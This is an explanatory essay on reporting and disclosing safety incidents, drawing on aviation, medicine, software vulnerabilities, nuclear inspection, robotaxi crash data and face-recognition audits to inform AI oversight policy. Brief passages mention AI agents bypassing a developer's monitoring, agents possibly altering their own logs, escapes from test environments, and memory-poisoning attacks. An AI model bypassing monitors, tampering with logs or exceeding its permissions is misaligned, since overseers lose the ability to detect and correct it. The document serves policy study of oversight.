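The risk that publicity will reduce reporting depends on where the information comes from. A plane crash or a death in hospital leaves witnesses, so a firm that must report it will struggle to hide it. Publicity mostly gives the firm a reason to argue that the reporting rule doesn't cover the event. A near miss leaves no damage, so if the few people who know about it keep quiet, nobody notices that a report is missing. Inspectors can open a fridge or read a computer log without relying on a report, although unhelpful staff can slow them down.

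Near misses easily go unreported, and they are by far the most common incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which about 82% of reported incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm.

### How aviation divides the work

In the US, separate bodies handle aviation accidents and near misses, and neither can punish anyone. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and publishes its findings, including names. In 2025, for example, it reported that an Alaska Airlines jet that lost a panel in flight was already missing four critical bolts when the airline received it. Wei and Heim think firms cooperate more readily because the board has no regulatory power and because taking part gives them access to information about the accident.

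A crash in December 1974 led to the scheme for near misses. A TWA crew approaching Dulles Airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and just missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

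The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and pilots, pays for the resulting Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA, which has no power over either, has run it since 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation sends NASA an account of something unsafe.
2. Two analysts read it within five working days. If the hazard is urgent, they alert whoever can fix it, without saying who reported it.
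3. Analysts choose some reports for fuller study and may telephone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA returns the slip bearing the reporter's name, which serves as proof of filing, and removes other identifying details.
5. The edited account goes into a public database, and NASA destroys the original.

Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the violation was inadvertent and the pilot filed a report within ten days. The immunity does not cover crimes, accidents, cases that show a pilot to be incompetent, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

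Anyone can read this scheme's edited accounts online, and only the identities stay secret. It is therefore a fairly open form of graded publication, although people often cite it as a success for secrecy. However, InvestigateWest reported some years ago that NASA had the staff to process and post only about 20% of reports.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early years and now generally gets more than 10,000. The pilots' association AOPA says about 42% of reports have nothing to do with broken rules, so immunity can't be the only reason people file them.

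In the EU, Regulation 376/2014 keeps aviation safety reports confidential but makes many of them mandatory. Pilots, controllers and other aviation staff must report listed safety events within 72 hours and can report others voluntarily. Authorities remove personal details from the records. They generally may not prosecute an honest mistake that they know about only from a report, though wilful misconduct and severe negligence are not protected. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), a paper on reporting security incidents that involve AI agents, cites this regulation as evidence that people can be required to report and still be treated leniently when they do.

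### What happened when the rules changed

An earlier US scheme provides the most direct evidence that protection matters. From 1968 to 1971, the FAA collected reports of near misses between aircraft, at first promising immunity. After about a year it withdrew the promise, reports "fell dramatically", and the FAA abandoned the scheme, according to *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980). When NASA took over a later FAA scheme in 1976, reports rose about tenfold. A tenfold drop would easily eliminate publication's advantage in the earlier break-even example.

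Both claims come from testimony to Congress in 1979 by aviation groups that were fighting to keep immunity, and Eisenbraun gives no counts for the earlier schemes. The claims are also more about punishment than publicity. The 1976 change meant that reports went to a neutral recipient instead of a distrusted regulator, and it brought the backing of the pilots' and controllers' organisations. Nobody can therefore say how much of the increase came from confidentiality.

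The 1979 dispute began when the FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending immunity while keeping reporters anonymous. The president of the airline pilots' union warned that no pilot or controller would then give detailed information. The FAA settled for a narrower change. From 1979, a report protected only the person who filed it, and no longer everyone involved in the incident. Reporting has since grown enormously, so this partial loss of protection did not permanently reduce the number of reports. It may even have increased it, because each crew member now had a reason to file.

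Bond had a reasonable complaint. In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots, and he said immunity had blocked another 116. At least one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. A congressman who examined the figures replied that about 28% of the blocked cases had failed only because the FAA did not ask NASA about them in time.

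After most US air traffic controllers lost their jobs in the 1981 strike, the FAA cited falling numbers of reported near collisions as a sign that flying was still safe. A consumer group used the Freedom of Information Act to get the raw reports and found that many had never reached the FAA's database. The agency then raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and for 1984 from 299 to 589, according to Moore (1987), in *Aviation Safety*. Pilots filed 758 reports in 1985, so the disclosure evidently did not stop them from reporting. But the FAA had also changed how it collected reports that year and insisted that the earlier and later figures were not comparable.

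The other episode began in January 2009, when a US Airways jet hit a flock of geese and came down in the Hudson River. Journalists asked for the FAA's records of wildlife strikes. The FAA proposed keeping them secret, arguing that airports and airlines might stop voluntarily reporting strikes if the public could see who had had them. The transportation secretary overruled the agency, and the database went online that April. By the FAA's count, annual reports rose from about 7,500 in 2008 to more than 11,000 in 2013.

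This is the closest thing to a direct test of publication by name, and reporting did not collapse as feared. However, the Hudson landing had made people in aviation more alert to birds, which could have hidden a modest drop in reporting. A bird strike is also less embarrassing than misreading a clearance, so pilots who report errors to NASA might respond quite differently if it published their names.

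Report counts are a poor guide to safety. NASA received 39% fewer reports in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the fleet, and the agency called the 2023 rebound a sign of a "healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but a fall in reports could also be good news if it reflected fewer accidents. Researchers can't tell from the count alone whether a change of policy has worked, so they need an independent measure of how many events took place.

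### Medicine's half of the bargain

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, proposed a similar division for hospitals in *To Err Is Human*. Hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries caused by medical care, and the public would have access to information about these cases. Less serious errors and near misses would go to voluntary, confidential schemes with legal protection.

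Congress enacted only the confidential half, in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The Act lets hospitals send reports to specialised safety organisations and generally keeps that material from the public and out of malpractice trials. There is still no general national duty to report serious harm, although many states have created their own.

In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file reports if the law shielded those reports from lawsuits. The physicians were saying what they would do, and their answers concerned lawsuits rather than press coverage. There is little good evidence that the 2005 Act increased reporting or made patients safer.

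For a 2012 review, the US health department's inspector general used the medical records of Medicare patients discharged in October 2008 to identify harm caused by their care, then checked whether hospital staff had reported it internally. Staff had reported about 14% of these events. For most of the rest, managers said staff had not thought of the event as something to report. The review covers a period just before the rules under the 2005 Act took effect, so it doesn't test the Act. But it found that staff left most harm unreported even though the public would not normally have seen the reports.

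Minnesota tried the public part of the Institute's plan. Since 2005 the state has published each hospital's serious events, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. The first report listed 99 events, and by 2008 the yearly total was above 300, largely because the state had widened its definitions. These totals show that hospitals keep reporting under a compulsory rule even when the state publishes their names, but not what share of events they report.

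### Reports that go missing anyway

Employers also under-report injuries when their reports aren't made public. The US government surveys employers about injuries each year and keeps individual answers confidential. When researchers compared Michigan employers' answers from 1999 to 2001 with workers' compensation claims and other records, they estimated that the survey missed up to 68% of work-related injuries and illnesses. Some employers may hide injuries to keep insurance costs down. Others keep poor records, or never learn that a worker's bad back came from the job.

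Even a close copy of the NASA scheme can fail. The Federal Railroad Administration set one up for railways, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railroad companies joined, and Wei and Heim report that some later left because they thought it ineffective. Confidentiality removes one reason people stay silent, but they must also see some benefit in reporting.

People who report problems also need someone to act on their reports. The FAA already had data on dozens of near misses around Washington's Reagan National Airport when a jet and a military helicopter collided there in January 2025, killing 67 people. Insurance Journal's *Close Calls at National Airport Raised Questions. Why Were No Changes Made?* (2025) reports that the data prompted no action, and that members of Congress apparently did not know about it when they voted to add flights at the airport. Publicity might have helped,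 but only if it had reached people willing to read the figures.

When reporting is compulsory, vague definitions may keep more information from being reported than publicity does. Some US states exempted encrypted data from their laws on reporting data breaches, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had taken the key too. Wei and Heim cite research that found 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about breaches in states that closed this loophole. The California and Illinois rules on AI incidents leave similar room for argument over whether a model used "deceptive techniques".

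Fear of lawsuits can also make reports less useful. Wei and Heim warn that firms may deliberately write less down if they expect a court to read their reports. A regulator would then receive reports on time, but they would contain very little information.

### Anonymity among six companies

Incident reporting in aviation depends on hiding who was involved, including companies. Eisenbraun records that the main aviation organisations agreed to support the NASA scheme only after the FAA removed references to individual airlines and aircraft makes and models from the database. AI developers might well ask for the same anonymity, but it would protect them much less.

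Suppose that each detail in a published account, such as the type of model or the month of the test, fits a third of the firms in an industry, and that the details are independent of one another. If there are *N* firms and the account contains *k* details, the expected number of other firms that also fit is

(*N* − 1) / 3<sup>*k*</sup>.

Among 800 railroads, an account that gives three details fits about 30 other firms, so readers can't tell whose incident it was. Among the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, it fits only about 0.2 other firms on average, and a reader who follows the industry can usually name the company.

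Pooled figures can also reveal information about a competitor's incidents. If a state announces that developers reported three escapes from test environments last year, a company that reported two of them knows that the third belongs to a competitor. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could even craft reports to work out details of a rival's incident from the published totals. They suggest replacing written accounts with categories broad enough that each contains a good number of reports. With six companies, the categories would have to be very broad, and an entry such as "agent exceeded its permissions" would give other developers little idea of what to look for.

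A public report can hide a person's identity more easily than a company's, because an AI developer has hundreds or thousands of staff. The report can name the company without revealing which engineer spoke up. The engineer's manager may still work it out, since perhaps only five people knew about the incident, so staff need protection from retaliation as well as anonymity. The AI industry also lacks the strong unions that helped build trust in several of aviation's reporting schemes.

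Companies need a different arrangement, because they can't realistically remain anonymous. A regulator could offer lower penalties for prompt and complete reports while still publishing the company's name. FAS instead proposes a national AI incident hub that would allow confidential reports and restrict sensitive technical details to government agencies. That might produce more reports, but nobody has shown how many more there would be about incidents that only the developer knows about.

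### Checking reports against the logs

*AI Incidents* (2025), by Dixon and Frase of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, proposes mandatory reporting of both harm and near misses, and an independent body, modelled on the NTSB, to investigate serious cases. This goes further than the American aviation scheme, in which reporting most near misses is voluntary. A duty to report is hard to enforce when nobody else can see what happened, but this is less of a problem for AI than for hospitals because much of what an AI agent does is recorded automatically.

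Suppose a developer reports 30 incidents in a year. An inspector searches a random sample of its logs, without looking at the reports, and finds 20 incidents, of which the company had reported 8. The company's reporting rate is then about 8/20, or 40%, and its true number of incidents is about

30 × 20 / 8 = 75.

The inspector general used nearly the same method when reviewers checked hospital reports against medical records. A regulator could repeat the check after it started publishing reports and see whether the 40% fell. But with only 20 incidents in the sample, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%, so the regulator could detect only a large change from a single year's data. The method also underestimates the total if the incidents a company fails to report are the ones that leave the least evidence.

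Relying on logs works only if they are preserved and accurate. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs, normally for at least six months, but the rules won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest and may not cover a developer's in-house tests. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an attacker who corrupts an agent's memory gradually might go unnoticed for longer than six months. An agent might also alter the logs itself, so the developer would have to store them where its agents can't change them.

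Logs also record little of what people were thinking. About 70% of the early reports to NASA contained information about human error, and a NASA official told Congress that people often described mistakes they would not admit to anyone else. An AI company's logs could show that an agent had bypassed its monitor, but probably not that an engineer had warned about the flaw and her manager had told her to leave it until after the launch.

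## Security-sensitive findings and trade secrets

Outsiders had good reason to want to know that agents could bypass Anthropic's monitoring, but little need to know which setting allowed this. A public report can usually state the conclusion without such detail, though sometimes even the conclusion can do harm.

### What a reader could do with a finding

| Kind of finding | What the conclusion alone could do | What the detail could add |
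|---|---|---|
| Whether a company met a standard | Cost it customers, lawsuits or reputation | Usually little |
| Why an incident happened | The same | Help someone cause it again wherever the weakness remains |
| A flaw still open | Tell attackers where to look | Tell them how to get in |
| A dangerous capability | Attract people who want to misuse or steal the model | Give them usable instructions |
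| A commercial method | Tell rivals that an approach works | Let them copy it |

Publishing conclusions about compliance and the causes of incidents mostly harms the company, and that harm may be deserved. For example, an auditor can report that a developer ignored its own safety framework without helping attackers.

Flaws that haven't been fixed are harder to report safely. If an attacker would otherwise have to check 500 possible weak points, a report that places the flaw in a component with 20 of them makes the search 25 times shorter. A warning that a model can help people build weapons might also attract people who want to misuse it, or thieves if the model is not on sale. But governments and other developers can't prepare for a danger they don't know about, so there is a strong case for publishing the warning and withholding the test questions and answers.

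Commercial harm also usually comes from the details of a finding. But rivals would like to know some facts even without the details, such as how much AI is speeding up a company's research.

### Telling the owner first

Many software researchers who find an unfixed flaw use coordinated disclosure. They tell the software's owner privately and set a date for publication. The owner can use the time to write and distribute a fix but can't stop publication. Under the state AI laws, by contrast, the developer makes the redactions.

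The common limit on keeping a reported flaw private is 90 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, has applied it for years. From 2021 it also allowed up to 30 more days for users to install a fix, according to *Policy and Disclosure* (Silvanovich, 2026).

The main study of whether publication speeds up fixes is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010). It estimated that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. The data came from CERT, a US centre that coordinates disclosure, and the website SecurityFocus. For example, if a vendor had a 1% chance of fixing a secret flaw each day, 40% of such flaws would still be open after 90 days. If publication raised the daily chance to 2.5%, only 10% would still be open.

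The Shape of Code (2016), a blog that plotted data from the same research group, compared how long published and private flaws lasted and questioned the popular belief that publicity speeds up fixes. But people don't choose at random which flaws to publish, so a simple comparison can mislead if researchers tend to publish the flaws that vendors are slow to fix. The 2010 estimate is more persuasive than the raw curves because it adjusts for differences such as severity, but it comes from the software industry of the early 2000s.

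### What attackers do with published flaws

Secrecy does not stop all attacks. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitras (2013) searched data from 11 million computers running Symantec security software and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure. For 15 of the 18 flaws, the attacks affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers.

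After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by up to 100,000 times. Secrecy had apparently protected most users from ordinary criminals while leaving a few targets exposed to the most capable attackers. The study covers only exploited flaws, so it can't show how often secret flaws go unexploited.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that attacks on secret flaws rose slowly until publication and then fell quickly. Releasing a fix for a secret flaw caused a sudden rise in attacks, probably because attackers studied the fix to find the flaw.

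The most relevant comparison for deciding how much detail to publish is in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), which compares security flaws that researchers disclosed in full with flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure brought attacks sooner and spread them to more targets, although the total volume of attacks did not change. The effect was larger when researchers reported many flaws at once, perhaps because defenders were too busy to deal with them all. A short delay before releasing details is therefore valuable, and may be more so when defenders are overloaded.

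### Why 90 days is becoming 30

Delaying publication of a security flaw protects users only while attackers don't know about it. According to Schneier (2024), in *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) reported that attackers had already used most of 2023's top exploited flaws before they were disclosed, compared with less than half of 2022's.

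AI has since made flaws much easier to find. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and other people with similar tools can find the same ones. Suppose attackers have a 3% chance each month of discovering a particular secret flaw. It then has a 91% chance of staying secret for three months. If AI raises the monthly chance of discovery to 20%, the chance of staying secret falls to 51%, but cutting the delay to one month brings it back to 80%.

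Project Zero announced shorter limits on November 13, 2026. Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) did the same for flaws Anthropic finds in other people's software.

| | Project Zero | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Limit at the end of 2026 | 90 days | 90 days |
| New limit | 60 days from February 2, 2027; 30 days from January 3, 2028 | From January 1, 2027, 30 days for the more serious flaws and 45 for others |
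| Extra delay once a fix exists | None | 30 days before full technical details |
| Flaws that are slow to fix | Rare exceptions | A timetable agreed with the owner |

Silvanovich and Anthropic disagree about whether to withhold the details of a flaw after it is fixed. Silvanovich argues that attackers can now work out a flaw from its fix almost immediately, so withholding the details only creates a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic still waits, though for 30 days instead of 45. Silvanovich also rejects longer time limits for milder flaws, arguing that attackers are just as likely to find them. But attackers can do less damage with milder flaws, so Anthropic's distinction seems reasonable if owners can't fix everything at once.

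Software companies told Project Zero that very short deadlines could make them fix the flaws it reported before more dangerous ones, or stop trying to meet the deadlines at all. Project Zero is therefore shortening its deadline in stages. It also now publishes on a set date whether or not the flaw has been fixed, which leaves much less to negotiate. Previously, agreeing on whether a flaw was fixed often took several rounds of messages per report.

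Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced its reports of flaws within about a week of making them, a trial that Willis (2025) introduced. According to *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (Schneier, 2025), the notice names the owner and product and gives the report date and deadline. In November 2026, for instance, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page showed that Apple had received a report about "macOS Frameworks" on October 30 and that the 90 days would end on January 28.

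An AI evaluator could do the same. Outsiders would have known that a finding existed if METR had published a notice that it had reported a flaw in Anthropic's agent monitoring in March, with details due in June. Dye's investors could not know that there was a finding in their case.

### AI flaws with no quick fix

Some AI flaws are ordinary software problems and may be easier to fix than most. When a company runs a system on its own servers, it can change a faulty setting without waiting for millions of users to install an update, so a short delay before publishing the finding should be enough.

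Some flaws arise from how a model learned to behave. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) argues that the infrastructure for reporting AI flaws lags far behind that for software security, and that flaws in one provider's models can also appear in another's. It proposes standard flaw reports, legal protection for good-faith researchers and a better way to distribute reports to everyone affected.

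When several models share a flaw, there is no single owner to tell before publishing, as there usually is. If the finder tells only one developer, the others stay exposed, but each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. Publishing once the first developer has a fix could endanger the other developers' customers. Developers also can't recall downloaded copies of a model, so those copies may never be fixed.

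The nearest software precedents are Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of processors from several manufacturers. Project Zero told the chip makers in June 2017, and the public learned of the flaws in January 2018. Silvanovich cites them as one of the rare exceptions to the deadline. The seven-month delay was long for software but limited, and the makers used it to prepare partial protections. An AI rule could likewise allow more time for shared flaws if the developers were using that time to reduce the danger.

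It is often unclear whether other AI systems have the same flaw. How to determine whether flaws in AI agents generalise is an open research question, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. They also note that real attackers have mostly preferred cheaper methods, such as phishing, to sophisticated attacks on models. A developer that wants to keep an unusual flaw secret for a long time should therefore have to explain who could use it and how much it would help them.

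### How the nuclear regulator divides its findings

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspects reactors for safety and security. It publishes its safety inspection reports, which name the plant and describe each fault, such as which pump failed and why the staff missed it. The reports also rate each fault's importance as green, white, yellow or red, with red the most serious.

The NRC withholds the details of security findings so that they can't help an attacker. It publishes the cover letters to the inspection reports and reveals whether a finding was green or "greater than green", a category that combines the three more serious colours. For a serious finding, the NRC has typically added in the letter that the plant corrected the problem, or put temporary protection in place, before the inspectors left. The NRC also sends Congress a yearly report on security inspections, including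 mock attacks on plants, and releases an unclassified version.

The public learns that a named plant had a serious security failure, which is embarrassing for its owner, but not which fence or camera was at fault. The NRC, not the plant, decides which details to withhold. The weakness of this arrangement is that outsiders can't tell whether the NRC rated a finding too leniently, or whether "greater than green" means white or red.

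This approach would work for the monitoring flaw at Anthropic, once the company had protected itself. It works less well for a flaw that nobody can fix. A reactor's operators can post extra guards while they repair a gate, but a label announcing a serious unfixed flaw in a model might prompt people to look for it.

### The US test for confidential business information

Trade secrets raise a different problem, because disclosure harms the company's profits, and that harm may never end. The US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets and "confidential" commercial information. For decades, most courts asked whether releasing such information was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. In 2006, while that test still applied, a federal judge told the road safety regulator to reconsider a rule that kept tyre safety data secret (Reporters Committee, *Tire Safety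 Data Should Be Public, Judge Says*, 2006).

The Supreme Court dropped the test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked how much individual shops took in food stamps, and a supermarket trade group fought the release. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when two things are true:

- Its owner customarily and actually keeps it private.
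- The owner gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

It left open whether information without such an assurance could also qualify.

A 2016 amendment to the Act partly restores the harm requirement by letting agencies withhold a record only if they reasonably foresee that its release would harm an interest the exemption protects. Even so, the 2019 test would cover much of what auditors see, because AI companies keep most internal test results private and the definition applies regardless of how much the public needs them. If a public-by-default rule used this definition for its trade secret exception, the exception would be very large.

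Lawmakers can avoid that by specifying which facts a company must publish. An agency can't easily do this alone, because the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to release protected business information without legal authority. But an agency can be careful about what it promises to keep private.

### Crash reports on automated driving

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes. The requirement covers automated driving systems, such as robotaxis, and driver-assistance systems that still need an attentive driver, such as Tesla's Autopilot. Companies must report the most serious crashes within five days of learning of them and other robotaxi crashes monthly, according to a 2026 NHTSA notice.

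NHTSA posts a redacted copy of the crash data on the 15th of each month, according to the National Archives' *Request for Disposition Authority* (2024). Readers can see the company, the vehicle and how severe the crash was. But companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the system's version, whether the car was within the conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021) shows that NHTSA identified the same three fields in advance when the scheme began. Consumer Reports (2026) accepts that some technical details deserve protection but objects to letting companies redact the written accounts.

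Tesla was for a time the only robotaxi operator to redact all of its crash accounts, according to Electrek. Its entries carried a standard line that they "may contain confidential business information". Bloomberg Government's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) reported that Tesla's robotaxis had been in 14 crashes in about eight months. Because of the redactions, the public knew this total in February 2026 but not how the crashes had happened.

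In May Tesla released the accounts of all 17 crashes it had reported. Electrek concluded that most were not the automated system's fault. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that at least two seem to have happened while a person was driving the car remotely. Tesla's secrecy had probably made its system look worse than it was and hidden a problem with its remote drivers that other operators could have learned from.

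Later accounts also contain little that a rival could copy. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026. It describes a robotaxi that hit a pothole near roadworks at about 29 miles per hour and a passenger who later claimed to have sought medical care.

Tesla continued to redact its driver-assistance reports. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that had stopped in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla had redacted the reasons. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal, and found that nobody had publicly connected those four to the system.

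A count without an explanation is easy to misread. A crash that happened while driver assistance was on may have had another cause, and NHTSA warns that some crashes appear more than once in its data.

*The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the missing fields. Tesla argued that competitors could use them to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, according to The Drive's *Elon Musk's Tesla Cries Competitive Harm Over Self-Driving Crash Data Disclosure*. In spring 2026 a federal judge agreed that the version data and crash accounts were confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm. But the judge found that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the data on design conditions would cause such harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026).

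Tesla's argument shows why it is difficult to treat all competitive harm alike. Customers also want to assess how well the system works, and a company can lose sales because rivals copied its engineering or because buyers learned that its product was less safe. Losing sales to copying might discourage useful research, but helping buyers avoid less safe products is one of the main reasons to publish safety findings.

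The same problem has arisen with an official examination. On September 3, 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met federal safety standards. Tesla began commercial service with the car the same day. NHTSA published its reason for the inquiry in *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). It sent Tesla 21 questions, but the public version of Tesla's answer contained no information, according to *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026).

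### When "security" means embarrassment

Suppose an auditor finds that nobody at an AI company has read its monitoring alerts for six weeks. The company could fairly ask to keep this secret until someone starts reading them, since an attacker could use the information. After that, secrecy would only spare the company embarrassment. But a company that can redact findings on security grounds has no reason to say when the danger has passed.

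Requiring written reasons for withholding a passage is the easiest remedy, but Tesla's standard line shows that it achieves little when any wording is accepted. A useful reason would identify who could misuse the passage, how, and when the danger should end. The label "security-sensitive" would not be enough. Even good reasons need review by someone who can reject them, which is how the *Post* won its point about design conditions.

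Courts can provide that outside review, but slowly. The Department of Justice's *Court Decisions Overview* lists a case, begun in 2025, in which the publisher Tax Analysts sought the "data cards" that describe the US tax agency's AI models. The agency claimed that a law enforcement exemption protected much of the cards' content, and in October 2026 the judge ruled only partly in its favour. A ruling that arrives a year after an AI audit may be useful mainly for historical research and later lawsuits.

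A technical reviewer who could see the original would be faster, and wouldn't need to check every redaction. If 10% of a company's redactions were improper, a random sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one improper redaction. The reviewer would be another possible source of leaks, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn that attackers may target reporting systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest a precaution for audits that would also work here, which is to let only some team members see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict nondisclosure agreement.

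Expiry dates deal best with security claims that were true when the company made them. They require the company to ask for more time, whereas NHTSA reviews confidentiality claims only for "possible future release", according to PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Wants More Data on Robotaxi Crashes*. Somebody must still enforce the date. When Anthropic shortened its time limits for publishing flaws in other people's software, it had not yet published some serious ones it had reported more than 90 days earlier, and it gave the software's owners another 30 days.

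A single time limit would not suit every finding. Details of a flaw on a company's own servers could be published within a month or so of the report, while details of a flaw shared by several models might need repeated extensions of secrecy, each with a new reason. Instructions for using a dangerous capability may have to stay secret indefinitely. Commercial methods lose value as competitors catch up, so a company that wanted to withhold the software version listed in a three-year-old crash report should have to show that a rival could still profit from knowing it.

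## What happened when AI findings were published or withheld

AI companies' short record with published findings starts with Gender Shades, an audit of software that guesses from a photograph whether someone is male or female. In May 2017 the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii. The products almost never misjudged lighter-skinned men but got up to about a third of darker-skinned women wrong. The audit named the companies, and *The New York Times* covered it in February 2018.

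### The companies that the audit named

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and a smaller company, Kairos (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest group error rates.

| Company | In the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
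| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Amazon | No | No figure | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | No figure | 22.5 |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their overall error rates also fell, by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points, so the companies had not narrowed the gap by misclassifying more lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini had no 2017 figures for Amazon or Kairos, the two companies that seemed to have had no warning, so they couldn't tell whether these had improved more slowly than the companies named in the first audit. Amazon could have halved its gap over the same months. Kairos knew about the first audit, because its chief executive had responded to it publicly. Buolamwini was also judging the effect of her own work.

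The timing makes it hard to credit the improvements to publication alone. On December 19, 2017, seven weeks before the newspaper story, Buolamwini and Gebru sent the companies a copy of the paper with the names removed. This was coordinated disclosure applied to bias. IBM had updated results ready when the audit came out. The companies may have responded to the private warning, to the publication or to knowing that publication was coming. IBM released its new version first, after 66 days, and improved the least. Microsoft and Megvii took about 190 days.

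Because the auditors had published their method, outsiders could also check IBM's reply. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 17%. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence. A customer who needs an answer for every photograph would see an error rate closer to 17%.

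### Better at the task in the news

The second audit put Amazon in the headlines. In October 2019 Raji, Gebru and colleagues (2020), in *Saving Face*, tested Amazon, Microsoft and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. Amazon's gap between the best and worst groups in guessing sex had fallen from 31.4 points in 2018 to 0.5, and Microsoft's was 0.25. Clarifai, which had no earlier public audit, had a gap of 19.1 points. The photographs differed from those of 2018, so Amazon's fall is only a rough measure of its progress. But Clarifai's poor result on the same photographs suggests that Amazon had improved and had not merely faced an easier test.

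The three companies also sold software that guesses a person's age, which the earlier audits had not examined. The gap on that task was about 29 points at both Microsoft and Amazon, compared with 11 at Clarifai. Raji and colleagues suggest that public audits may push companies to fix only the tasks that auditors have tested. Los Angeles restaurant owners could similarly deal with the cockroaches and leave the refrigerator alone.

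The improvement was in guessing people's sex from photographs. The larger worry about face recognition remained, because matching two faces is a different task, and mistakes in it can lead police to arrest the wrong person. When the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms in 2019, many wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were Asian or African American than when they were white.

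The audit reached people who would never buy the software. Amazon shareholders, civil rights groups and members of Congress cited it in letters about police use of the technology. In June 2020, after nationwide protests for racial equality, IBM left the market, and Microsoft and Amazon said they would stop selling to the police, Amazon for at least a year. The protests were the immediate cause, though the audit had given the companies' critics figures to use.

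### New York's missing hiring audits

Buolamwini and Gebru could test the software without permission because they could use it as any customer would. Most audits need the company's cooperation, and New York City has tried to compel it. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have an outsider audit those tools every year for race and sex bias and to post a summary of the results on their websites.

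The main figure in each audit is an impact ratio. If a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.8. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 complies as long as it posts the figure. Any benefit has to come from publicity or from people using the published figures to enforce other laws.

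For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for these audits in late 2023 as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice telling applicants about the tool. Of the 267 employers with openings in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

Few employers posted audits, partly because each could decide whether the law applied to it. The city's law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. A bank that ranks applicants purely by a software score would have to publish an audit, but a bank that uses the same software and gives the score a weight of 30% and the interview 35% would not. Nobody outside the second bank could check those weights. Of 26 employers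 that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

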